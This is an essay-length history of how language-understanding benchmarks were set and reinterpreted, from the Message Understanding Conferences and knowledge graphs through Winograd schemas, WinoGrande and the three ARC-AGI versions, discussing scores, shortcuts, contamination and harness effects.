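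Machines overtook people on SuperGLUE about eighteen months after overtaking them on GLUE. If a company had tied a safeguard to human-level language understanding and then switched from GLUE to SuperGLUE as its test, the switch would have delayed the safeguard by that long. No company had done this. The papers introducing these tests presented the human score as a target for researchers, with no safeguard attached, and AI companies began publishing if-then commitments only in 2023, more than two years after machines passed the human score on SuperGLUE.

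## Extracting facts from text, from the Message Understanding Conferences to knowledge graphs

Information extraction is the automatic search of ordinary text for particular kinds of fact, which a program then enters in a database. Researchers developed it largely through the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of contests funded by the US government. By 2004, specialists no longer described the work as understanding. Cunningham's reference article *Information Extraction, Automatic* (2004) puts its account of the field's origins under the heading "Language Computation Without Understanding". When researchers began to drop the word, their best programs were still missing about half of what they were supposed to find, so the change may not be an example of the AI effect, although it resembles one.

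### Filling in a form about a bombing

A US Navy laboratory started the Message Understanding Conferences in 1987 with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The seventh and last took place in 1998. They were mainly contests in which each research group received sample texts and instructions, wrote a program and ran it unchanged on texts the group had not seen. The organisers then compared the output with answers that people had prepared.

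*Survey of the Message Understanding Conferences*, by Sundheim and Chinchor, traces the conferences from their start in 1987, when six groups brought programs to read a few paragraphs from naval messages, with no agreed task or score. Two years later the task was to fill in a *template*, a form with one slot for each fact wanted. The first template had ten slots, for facts such as which side started an encounter at sea, what weapon it used and what the result was. In 1991 the organisers switched to news articles about terrorism in Latin America. By 1993 the template for joint ventures between companies had more than 40 slots.

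One of the terrorism articles begins with El Salvador's president-elect condemning the killing of the attorney general, Roberto Garcia Alvarado, and blaming the FMLN, a guerrilla movement. Further down, the reader learns that guerrillas had put a bomb on his vehicle, that his driver escaped unhurt and that one of his two bodyguards did not. Appelt, Hobbs and colleagues (1993), in *FASTUS*, give part of the correct template:

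| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 19 Apr 89 |
| Location | El Salvador: San Salvador |
| Incident type | Bombing |
| Perpetrator | "urban guerrillas" |
| Perpetrator's organisation | "FMLN" |
| Confidence | Suspected or accused by authorities |
| Physical target | "vehicle" (some damage) |
| Human targets | "Roberto Garcia Alvarado", attorney general (death); "driver" (no injury); "bodyguards" (injury) |

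The same article mentions an earlier attack on the vice-president-elect's home, and the program must leave that attack out of this form. About half the articles in the collection required no form, according to Sundheim's *Overview of the Fourth Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference*, so a program also had to recognise irrelevant articles.

### Two ways to fill in the form

SRI International, a research institute in California, tried two opposite approaches. Its first system, TACITUS, was meant to understand the whole text. It tried to prove each sentence true and treated any assumptions the proof needed as information the writer had left unsaid. TACITUS achieved 24 per cent recall and 40 per cent precision. It was also slow, because it reasoned at length about every sentence although only about a tenth of the text was relevant.

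SRI then built FASTUS, which makes four passes through an article:

1. It looks for 253 trigger words, such as "hostage", to find the sentences worth processing.
2. It groups neighbouring words into short phrases, such as "more than 30 peasants".
3. It compares the order of the phrases with 95 patterns. One pattern is a perpetrator, the word "attacked", a target and a device.
4. It merges partial records that seem to describe the same incident.

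SRI needed three and a half weeks to prepare FASTUS for the terrorism task. The program processed more than 2,000 words a minute, and its 44 per cent recall and 55 per cent precision were among the best results in the 1992 contest. Converted to F1, SRI's score rose from 0.30 with TACITUS to 0.49 with FASTUS.

FASTUS's mistakes on the Garcia Alvarado article show how little of it the system understood. One sentence mentions the police, the driver and the two bodyguards, and the next reads "One of them was injured." FASTUS took "them" to mean the police. It also merged its record of the unhurt driver with the attack on the vice-president-elect's home. A reader who followed the story would be unlikely to make either mistake.

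Knowledge of language was still useful. FASTUS needed a good deal of grammar to recognise its phrases, and Sundheim and Chinchor cite an analysis of the 1991 systems in which pattern matching worked well only in combination with linguistic techniques. But fully analysing every sentence was a disadvantage in the contests. New York University's group, which had relied on full analysis since the 1970s, stopped using it for the 1995 contest. The group's leader explains in a memoir, *MUCKing In, or Fifty Years in Information Extraction* (Grishman, 2025), that a system able to analyse only a few sentences a minute could run through the practice articles just once or twice a day. Teams had one month to prepare, so those with slow programs had almost no time to find and fix errors.

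### How "understanding" dropped out

Beth Sundheim, who ran the evaluations for the Navy, at first expected them to measure understanding. *Plans for a Task-Oriented Evaluation of Natural Language Understanding Systems*, which she wrote for the 1989 contest, listed "depth of understanding" among the things that recall would reveal. She also included naval messages that reported intentions or other matters of no interest, because a program that relied too heavily on words like "attack" would wrongly fill in a form for them.

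Her vocabulary changed gradually. The titles of two of her later papers, *Extending the Scope of Text Understanding Systems Evaluation* (1990) and *Evaluating Text Understanding Systems* (1992), still included "text understanding". In her overview of the 1992 contest, she wrote that extraction requires "understanding", putting the word in quotation marks, but that it is "a more limited challenge" than representing everything in a text. A year later, she and Chinchor judged extraction excellent for showing what current technology could be used for, but less useful for drawing attention to the hard, general problems of language. They explained that the effort of getting through a contest tempted teams to use quick solutions.

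Appelt, Hobbs and colleagues (1993) at SRI were blunter in *Description of the JV-FASTUS System Used for MUC-5*. The last letters of FASTUS stand for "Text Understanding System", and they called the acronym "somewhat misleading". They wrote that extraction is a much simpler problem, in which most of the text is irrelevant and the author's purposes and shades of meaning hardly matter.

Success cannot explain the change, at least for reports of events. The best scores by 1998 appear in Chinchor, in *MUC/MET Evaluation Trends*:

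| Task | Best F1, 1995 | Best F1, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Find and classify names | 97 | 94 |
| Collect the details given about each person or organisation | 80 | 87 |
| Find relations, such as who works for whom | not yet a task | 76 |
| Fill in a whole event template | 57 | 51 |

People did better than programs on events. In a study of the joint-venture templates, the best analyst achieved 82 per cent recall and 84 per cent precision. The event topic changed between contests, so the fall from 57 to 51 does not mean that programs got worse, but the scores show no sign of a breakthrough either.

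The evidence favours a mixture of the other two explanations. The organisers had already narrowed the task in 1989, when they reduced a message to ten slots, and the name changed to match a few years later. The narrower task then flourished because the broader one was going badly. Cunningham describes the distinction between extraction and understanding as a response to the poor performance of general language analysis. Partial success also helped. Sundheim, in *The Message Understanding Conferences*, writes that the promise shown between 1987 and 1991 led the government to include extraction in Tipster, a larger research programme. A government agency could more easily justify paying for a partly working tool that filled in forms than for a partly working system meant to understand whole texts.

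The researchers tried to keep the larger goal. In *Message Understanding Conference*, Grishman and Sundheim describe a planning meeting in December 1993 at which participants worried that programs were relying more and more on shallow pattern matching. With strong encouragement from DARPA, the planners added three tests of deeper understanding to the next contest. Programs would have to decide which phrases refer to the same thing, which sense of a word the writer intended and how the parts of a sentence relate to one another. But the volunteers preparing the answers had trouble with all three tests, and only the first was kept. For example, the dictionary they used for word senses made distinctions too fine for them to apply consistently, and almost every new kind of sentence raised new questions about structure.

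This is a weak case of the AI effect by the three checks. Sundheim revised her view, which counts against her on the first check. But she had presented the 1989 contest as a small step towards measuring systems, and had set no score that would count as proof of understanding. She and SRI also gave their reasons for the narrower description while programs were still well behind people.

Finding names comes closest to being an exception. Most teams exceeded 90 per cent recall and precision in 1995, and Grishman and Sundheim saw little point in repeating the task under the same rules. Yet the planners had designed it as an easy task with immediate practical uses, and companies were soon selling the technology. The organisers ran the test again in 1998 on articles from a different news source, and tried versions in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Researchers also disagreed about whether programs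 had reached human-level performance. Cunningham accepted in 2004 that they had, but Chinchor had written that programs and people still differed significantly.

The same results could also be described as success or failure. Two undated sets of Middlesex University lecture notes by a former contestant give opposite reasons for the end of the contests. *Information Extraction* says they stopped because the participants had "essentially solved the problem", while *Text Extraction* says there were "no more advances". Both put the best systems at about 60 per cent.

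### From a sentence to a knowledge graph

The 1998 relation task came close to producing a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. One answer linked a naval officer, Dennis Gillespie, to the Navy by the relation *employee_of*. Suppose a program has to extract such triples from this sentence: "Born in Warsaw, Marie Curie moved to Paris, married Pierre Curie and won the Nobel Prize in Physics with him in 1903."

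First, the program finds the *entities*, which are the people, places and things the sentence mentions. Here they are Warsaw, Marie Curie, Paris, Pierre Curie and the prize. The program should also work out that "him" refers to Pierre.

The next step is *entity linking*, in which the program matches each mention to an entry in the graph. The graph should have separate entries for Warsaw in Poland and Warsaw in Indiana, for example. The program also has to recognise when an entity has no entry, or it will attach the new fact to the wrong one.

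The program then classifies the relation between each pair of entities, choosing from a fixed list such as *born in*, *lived in*, *married* and *won*. Finally, it checks whether the graph already contains the resulting triples and stores any that are new. A simple triple has no place for the year 1903, so the graph needs some other way to attach the date to the award.

To score the program, a person writes down the triples that the sentence supports and compares them with the output.

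| Reference triple | Program's triple | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw in Poland) | (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw in Indiana) | Wrong link |
| (Marie Curie, lived in, Paris) | (Marie Curie, born in, Paris) | Wrong relation |
| (Marie Curie, married, Pierre Curie) | (Marie Curie, married, Pierre Curie) | Correct |
| (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics) | (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics) | Correct |
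| (Pierre Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics) | none | Missed |

Two of the program's four triples are correct, and the reference set has five, so precision is 0.50, recall is 0.40 and F1 is 0.44. If the grader compared only the words and ignored the links, "Warsaw" would count as correct and F1 would rise to 0.67. The lenient score would hide the error, which is serious because anyone who later consults the graph will see the triple without the sentence that would have exposed it.

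Later government evaluations made linking central. The Automatic Content Extraction programme, which ran from 2000 to 2008, covered news more broadly, with 33 types of event in 2005, but it still judged programs almost entirely on one document at a time. Its successor, the knowledge base population tasks of the Text Analysis Conferences, began in 2009. Grishman, who coordinated one of them, describes two main tasks. In entity linking, a program matched names in a large collection of texts to entries in a knowledge base, or reported that no entry existed. In slot filling, it searched the collection for missing facts about a given entity, much as an analyst compiles a file on someone from scattered reports.

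Google made the idea familiar to the public in May 2012 with its Knowledge Graph, which supplied the boxes of facts beside search results. It started with more than 500 million people, places and things and about 3.5 billion facts. Much of this came from human-compiled sources such as Wikipedia and the public database Freebase, so its size was poor evidence that machines could read. Google still promoted this database as a step towards a search engine that understands the world a little more as people do. In 1993, SRI had found the word "understanding" misleading for a program that read the news.

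### Language models as knowledge bases and as extractors

In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, asked whether anyone needed to build the database. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* they gave BERT, the language model that had done well on GLUE, sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked its top prediction. On a large set of facts from Wikipedia, the larger version of BERT was right 32.3 per cent of the time. An extraction system that had read the relevant sentences, and had help linking names to entities, scored 33.8 per cent. The near-tie was surprising because nobody had trained BERT to store facts. On a smaller set of facts about people's births and deaths, BERT was right only 10.5 per cent of the time.

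Some of those correct answers were guesses based on names. Nina Poerner and colleagues soon showed that BERT tended to label a person with an Italian-sounding name as Italian, and that its scores fell when they removed questions that could be answered from names. The reading tests had a similar shortcut problem. In a knowledge graph, an editor can trace a triple to its source and delete it if it is wrong, whereas a fact in a language model has no separate entry to inspect.

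Developers now often extract facts by describing the relations they want to a language model, which returns triples without the months of pattern writing that the old contests required. In *KGGen* (2025), Belinda Mo and colleagues used such a system to turn 100 articles into graphs, then checked whether each graph preserved 15 known facts from its article. Their system preserved about 66 per cent of the facts, compared with about 48 per cent for GraphRAG, a Microsoft tool that also uses a language model, and about 30 per cent for an older extractor. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so these figures are better read as a minimum for current systems. The test also penalised only lost facts, so a graph could score well while containing false triples, which are the worse error for many uses.

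These percentages can't be compared directly with the scores of 51 to 57 from the 1990s because the tasks and scoring rules differ. The clearest advance is in preparing a system for a new topic, which took weeks of expert work with FASTUS and takes a paragraph of instructions with a language model. Grishman calls the effect of language models on extraction promising, but adds that results still depend on the quality of the training data and how closely it matches the text being analyzed.

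### A component of understanding, or a substitute for it

Hard cases give researchers a good argument for seeing extraction as part of understanding. Sundheim and Chinchor give the example of a vehicle whose roof collapsed when a bomb went off. Any reader infers that the explosion damaged the vehicle, but programs of the time often missed this because the article didn't say so in those words. Filling in the damage slot requires the kind of causal knowledge that Schank had wanted his story programs to have. Riloff (1999) connects extraction to understanding in her title, *Information extraction as a stepping stone toward story understanding*. Hobbs, in *Information Extraction from Biomedical Text*, places extraction midway between keyword search and understanding a full text.

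FASTUS outscored a system designed to understand text, using a list of patterns and no information about what a bomb is. A good extraction score therefore cannot show understanding by itself. For events, there is a persuasive objection that a score of 0.49 is not good, and that programs of this kind stalled around 60 per cent because the remaining answers required inference. The objection is much weaker for names, where programs scored in the mid-90s using local clues such as "Mr." before a word or "Inc." after it.

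Whether a program counts as understanding depends on which template slots it can fill. Under Goldstein and Stanovsky's functional definition, a program that matched expert analysts on difficult event templates would understand that task, but only that task. A template records only what its designers chose to include, so even a perfectly filled one for the Garcia Alvarado article would leave out why the president-elect wanted to blame the FMLN.

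### Did a modest name keep extraction out of safety debates?

There is little sign that dropping the word "understanding" made people less worried about what these programs could do, as it should have if the label mattered. The contests kept the word in their name until they ended in 1998, and it does not seem to have prompted concerns about control. Grishman's memoir covers fifty years of work for the Navy, DARPA and others and mentions no such concerns. The more obvious explanation for the lack of concern is that the programs filled in forms and took no actions of their own, so there was little to lose control of.

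The intelligence uses were public from the start. The 1989 naval template had separate records for American and enemy attacks. Cunningham illustrates the technology with an imaginary system for analysts tracking international drug dealing. The system records people, companies, banks and telephones, and the links between them, but it does not record how two people are linked. In his sample news story, police arrest a businessman for drug smuggling and his lawyer denies the charge. The system would link the businessman to his lawyer in the same way as to an accomplice.

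This kind of use did alarm the public. In 2002 DARPA set up Total Information Awareness, a programme to find terrorists by searching for patterns in huge collections of records. One part of it, Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, aimed to extract connections between people, organisations and events from text. Newspapers brought the programme to wide attention in November 2002. The public alarm led Congress to restrict the programme in February 2003 and end its funding that September, although Congress allowed some of the tools to continue in foreign intelligence work.

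Critics of the programme worried about privacy and what officials would do with the results, whether or not the software understood anything. Calling the technology data processing did not deflect their criticism, because they objected to the processing of personal data itself. Congress acted within a year of the first widespread coverage, when extraction programs still got many events wrong. These errors were, if anything, a further reason for concern, because a false link could put an innocent person under suspicion.

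## Winograd schemas and ARC, two tests published before machines could pass them

Nobody had said what score on SQuAD or in the extraction contests would count as understanding, so nobody could later go back on a stated standard. The people who designed Winograd schemas and ARC, a collection of abstract puzzles, did publish their views on what success would show, years before any machine came close. Several of them kept writing about the tests after machines had succeeded.

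### The trophy and the suitcase

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, where the difference changes what a pronoun refers to:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. Most readers work this out without noticing. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a similar pair about councillors who refused demonstrators a permit because they "feared" or "advocated" violence. A program receives one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and picks one of two answers, so guessing scores about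 50 per cent.

The sentences are paired to defeat shortcuts. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, which is no better than guessing. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern also ruled out pairs that could be solved by word associations, such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", where the answer is obvious because pills can't be pregnant. They wanted a "Google-proof" test, one that no simple statistic from a large body of text would solve. They noted in brackets that this assumed nobody had posted the answers on the web.

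"The Winograd Schema Challenge" gave two versions of what success would show. The stronger was that anything that answered a series of its questions correctly would very probably be "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". Defending that would have meant taking a side in a philosophical dispute that Turing had avoided, so the paper settled for the weaker claim that the machine would be "engaging in behaviour that we would say shows thinking in people". The pass mark was near-human accuracy, presumably close to 100 per cent.

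"The Winograd Schema Challenge" (2012) is less clear about method. It expects a successful program to need common sense about space, time, emotions and much else, probably written out in a formal language. If statistical methods work better, it says, "so be it". But a few paragraphs later it says that a system using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything like reasoning, would not be within the spirit of the test. This ambiguity mattered later because people disagree about whether language models, which learn from the statistics of text, acquire world knowledge in doing so, and both sides can quote the paper.

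### From 58 to 90 per cent

The challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. Six programs attempted a qualifying round of 60 pronoun problems, and the best scored 58 per cent. The organisers' web page, also titled *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, records that they awarded no prizes and did not hold the second round.

Scores then rose quickly. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces the results on the standard collection of 273 sentences. A rule-based program reached 57 per cent in 2018. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, and others got 72.5 per cent from a version of BERT, and by November a group at the Allen Institute for AI had reached 90.1 per cent. The researcher Ed Hovy had predicted in 2011 that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge.

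The score of 90.1 per cent was close to human accuracy, since people had scored only 92 per cent on 143 of the same sentences in 2015, but it was not close to 100 per cent. Whether it was a pass depends on which half of the pass mark one applies.

Critics found that simple word associations would solve 37 of the sentences. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. Word associations are enough to pick the roof, because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees.

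In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for subtler clues that a system scoring 89.7 per cent might be using. They deleted both candidates from each sentence, leaving fragments like "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and had the system choose between the candidates anyway. It was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent or so expected on a test without clues. When they gave credit only for answering both twins correctly, the system's score fell to 79.4 per cent.

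These results show that the test was flawed, but the flaws explain only part of the score. When Elazar and colleagues left out the 37 guessable sentences, the system still scored 89.5 per cent. Under the paired rule, it scored 79 per cent, while guessing would have earned 25. More damagingly, they found that language models with no extra training on Winograd-style questions did no better than chance under a strict version of the test. They concluded that systems learned the necessary knowledge from thousands of practice questions. That explanation fits the models they tested better than it fits GPT-3, which scored 88.3 per cent in 2020 without such practice.

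The other worry with GPT-3 is that the answers had leaked into its training text. The schemas had been on the web for years. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, cite counts that found 58 per cent of them in one large collection of training text and about 30 per cent in another, so the proviso of 2012 no longer held. OpenAI's researchers checked for leaks in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) by looking for long runs of matching words. They flagged 45 per cent of the Winograd questions as overlapping with GPT-3's training text, but the model did only 2.6 per cent worse on the rest. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) examined other degrees of overlap. According to Gevers and colleagues, it showed that accuracy drops significantly when contamination is kept low.

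The best evidence that leaks were not the main cause comes from GLUE, whose test questions included previously unreleased Winograd schemas. Systems reached 89 per cent on these in June 2019, compared with 96 per cent for people.

### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) set the record of 90.1 per cent on the Winograd schemas, but in *WinoGrande* they doubted that the score showed understanding. They built a much larger test and tried to automatically remove clues that gave away the answers.

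WinoGrande began with about 77,000 sentences, which paid online workers wrote in pairs. The researchers kept about 53,000 that other workers could answer without relying on word association. They used 6,000 of these to fine-tune a language model, which turned each remaining question into a list of numbers. Then they trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of those lists and had each one guess the answers to questions outside its sample. A question counted as too easy if more than three-quarters of the guesses about it were right. The researchers removed up to 500 of these questions at a time, then trained new classifiers and repeated the test. About 12,000 questions remained. One of the removed questions describes a monkey that loved some balls and ignored some blocks, and asks which he found exciting. A program can answer it by matching the positive word "exciting" to the thing the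 monkey loved.

The best system scored 79.1 per cent on the filtered questions, while people scored 94 per cent. The gap nearly closed in about two years, and Kocijan and colleagues report a system above 91 per cent by 2021. They also criticise the test because, by their count, 56 per cent of the filtered questions had lost their twin, which removes the main protection against shortcuts. One question that contains its own answer asks whether a waiter couldn't cover the round tables with the square tablecloths because the tables or the tablecloths were square.

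Gevers and colleagues found faults in 82 of the 1,267 questions that researchers usually use. They reworded the rest so that the missing word came last, and every model they tested did worse. The largest Llama 2 model, for example, fell from 78 to 70 per cent. Memorised answers explained little of its original score. However, the rewording also changed how they calculated a model's choice, which may explain some of the drop. The models they tested date from 2022 to 2024 and are weak by present standards.

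### A public retraction

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that a program's success on the schemas is "not a surrogate" for common sense, and still less for intelligence. Levesque did not co-write this paper, but Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had written the 2012 paper with him, did. They say they had assumed that a program would need common sense to pass and that a program that passed could also act intelligently, and that "both turned out to be false".

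"The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge" gives several reasons why a machine could pass the test without having common sense. The test covered too little, since Ernest Davis had written most of the schemas by hand and only one involves reasoning about what somebody else believes. Its designers had also assumed that a machine must resolve pronouns the way people do. Language models that did well on the schemas still gave nonsensical answers to everyday questions.

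The Winograd Schema Challenge is a better example of a moved standard than SQuAD, GLUE or the Message Understanding Conferences. Two of the three people who set the standard changed their minds after machines met it, though they had originally offered the test as something close to proof. The objection was old, which counts in their favour. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that people would invent clever brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding. In 2013 other researchers suggested making programs explain their answers, but the designers saw no clear way to grade explanations. The two who changed their minds also openly admitted that they had been wrong, instead of quietly redefining the word.

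The weak point in Kocijan and colleagues' verdict is its age, since the everyday blunders they cite came from models of 2022 or earlier. They suggested that a better test might be to have a machine read a long document and answer open questions about it, or carry out a new task from verbal instructions. People now use language models for both every day. But the paper set no passing score for either task, so a sceptic could dismiss success at them without contradicting it.

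### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that people who complain of the AI effect, or of moving goalposts, confuse the process of intelligence with the skill it produces. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and could have learned many other things. A chess program's skill, however, is evidence of its programmers' intelligence. So no single skill can demonstrate intelligence in a machine, except the skill of acquiring new skills across a wide range of tasks.

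He therefore defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" across a chosen scope of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. The invented puzzle below illustrates these terms. It uses the format of ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus that Chollet published with the definition, and a rule from one of his examples. R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and a dot is an empty cell.

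| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1, a row | R · · · B · | · · · R B · |
| Example 2, a row | · B · · R · | · B R · · · |
| Test, a column read downwards | R · · B · | ? |

The first example fits several rules. Red might move three cells to the right, go to the fourth cell, or move towards blue until the two touch. In the second example, red moves two cells to the left and stops in the third cell, so only the last rule fits both examples. In the column, red therefore moves down two cells, and the answer is · · R B ·.

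*Priors* are what the solver knew before starting, here that a coloured cell is an object that persists as it moves and can bump into another. *Experience* is the practice it gets, here two examples. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the test departs from that practice, as when the row becomes a column. *Scope* is the range of tasks used to measure the solver, and *skill* is how well it does on them. If two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less prior knowledge and less practice is more intelligent. A program would therefore deserve no credit for solving the puzzle if a programmer had typed in the rule about red and blue.

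Real ARC puzzles use ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, with about three examples each. Every cell of the answer has to be right. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only the knowledge that psychologists think infants have, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He kept some of them private so that developers couldn't prepare for them, and he insisted that unlimited training data should not be enough to get a good score. He proposed ARC as a measure of a humanlike form of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge.

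### Three versions in seven years

| Version | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | About 20% (competition winner, 2020) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, at release) | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

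No machine passed the first version of ARC for five years. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) recounts in *ARC-AGI-3* that the 2020 winner tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples, and that most entrants used similar methods for the next three years. The best method in the 2024 competition, which kept training a model during the test, scored 53.5 per cent. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more computing. The competition's grand prize required 85 per cent, but o3 was not an entry, and entrants faced tight limits on computing.

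ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and required more steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. The main leaderboard uses 120 unpublished puzzles and allows two attempts at each, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) gave o3's score as 3 per cent. In its report on its 2025 competition, ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, listed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model it had verified, with 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists 54 per cent for a system that repeatedly revised the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 a puzzle. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes the figure of 95.8 per cent from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its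 Head Gets Dumb*.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no instructions or stated goal. It has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then complete several levels that build on one another.

The score depends on how many actions the machine needs to finish each level. If a typical successful human player needs *h* actions and the machine needs *a*, the machine earns (*h*/*a*)², capped so that one lucky exploit can't dominate the score. A machine earns 25 per cent if it needs twice as many actions as the human, and 1 per cent if it needs ten times as many. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, so a machine that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent.

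### Why the setup changes the score

To play a game, a language model needs a *harness*, a program that shows it each frame, passes back its chosen action and controls how much of the past it can see. ARC Prize gave every model the same minimal harness, with one short prompt and no tools. It had good reason to distrust more elaborate harnesses. With one that researchers had built after studying some of the public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The improvement came from human knowledge of particular games.

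In July 2026 OpenAI complained of a different fault in the standard harness. Its paper *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with a summary, as it does in its own products. On the public games, the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

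This scoring rule penalizes forgetting especially heavily. A model that has to rediscover what a button does takes extra actions, and squaring the ratio increases the penalty. ARC Prize also stops a run when the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The later levels, which carry the most weight, depend on remembering what was learned on earlier ones.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, depended heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with an adapted one that preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long histories. The score with the standard harness was as low as 17.5 per cent, depending on how much reasoning the model was set to do, while the score with the adapted one stayed above 96 per cent at every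 setting, even with no extra reasoning.

The November scores show the same pattern. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on the adapted one. The models also rank differently on the standard setup, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than Astra, at 79 per cent, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

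OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the higher figure and declared the benchmark saturated. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to this and to the accompanying talk of AGI. The objection is fair insofar as the number was unlabelled, but it is weak as a claim about what Astra can do. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapted setup gives the closer comparison with people, and OpenAI had not built its memory settings for these games. The standard setup is still useful for comparing companies' models under identical conditions.

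### Did the definition stay fixed?

The central idea behind ARC has stayed the same. In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In 2026 ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill people can learn, as efficiently as they do. The outside survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* also finds that each version of the test addressed limitations revealed by progress on the previous one while keeping the focus on fluid intelligence.

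After machines first beat its puzzles, ARC Prize still held that the puzzles had measured something. It credits o1 and o3 with the first "non-zero fluid intelligence" in language models, and calls signalling the arrival of such systems the main achievement of the benchmark's first two versions. This is the opposite of the AI effect, though ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has an interest in saying that it detected something important.

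ARC Prize later argued that high scores on the old puzzles could mislead. In 2019 Chollet had believed that ARC puzzles were hard to generate artificially. By 2026 a company could have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, raising its score through sheer volume of training data, as Chollet had warned against. ARC Prize believes that this happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's numbering of colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. This shows that the model had seen a good deal of ARC material, but not how much that raised its score.

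The timing also supports ARC Prize. The foundation began work on the third version in 2025, while the best commercial model it had verified on ARC-AGI-2 still scored below 40 per cent. In *ARC Prize 2025*, published in January 2026, it explained that the new version would test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to find a goal.

With ARC-AGI-3, the foundation went further and said in advance that a system would beat the test if it matched human efficiency in actions, averaged over private games it had never seen. The foundation also expected machines to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games. On the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize conceded that its expectation had been wrong and wrote that Astra "clears this bar". At launch it had also said that official scores would use no special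 harness, but it now publishes results from both setups, a change that favours the machines.

It does not accept that Astra is AGI, and says it made clear at launch that a saturated score would not prove this. Its reason is that the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It says the series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, which it calls "definitionally a moving target".

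That phrase is the most open to criticism. If each test exists to find what machines still can't do, then no result on any of them can show that the gap has closed, and the people who write the tests can never be proved wrong. Chollet wrote in his own paper that a fair comparison between a machine and a person needs a fixed threshold of skill over a defined range of tasks, yet ARC Prize has set one for beating ARC-AGI-3 and never for AGI. Its best reply is that the series will naturally end when nobody can think of a task that is easy for ordinary people and hard for machines.

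But the standard for "easy for people" has loosened over the years. The puzzles went from half a minute to five minutes each. When ARC Prize says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two out of ten testers finished each one. Nobody expects one person to finish them all, and OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public set. A machine scoring 60 per cent would therefore look well short of human level if that means 100 per cent, but comfortably above it if that means the average tester's score. Taking a majority vote had similarly raised the human score in SQuAD 2.0.

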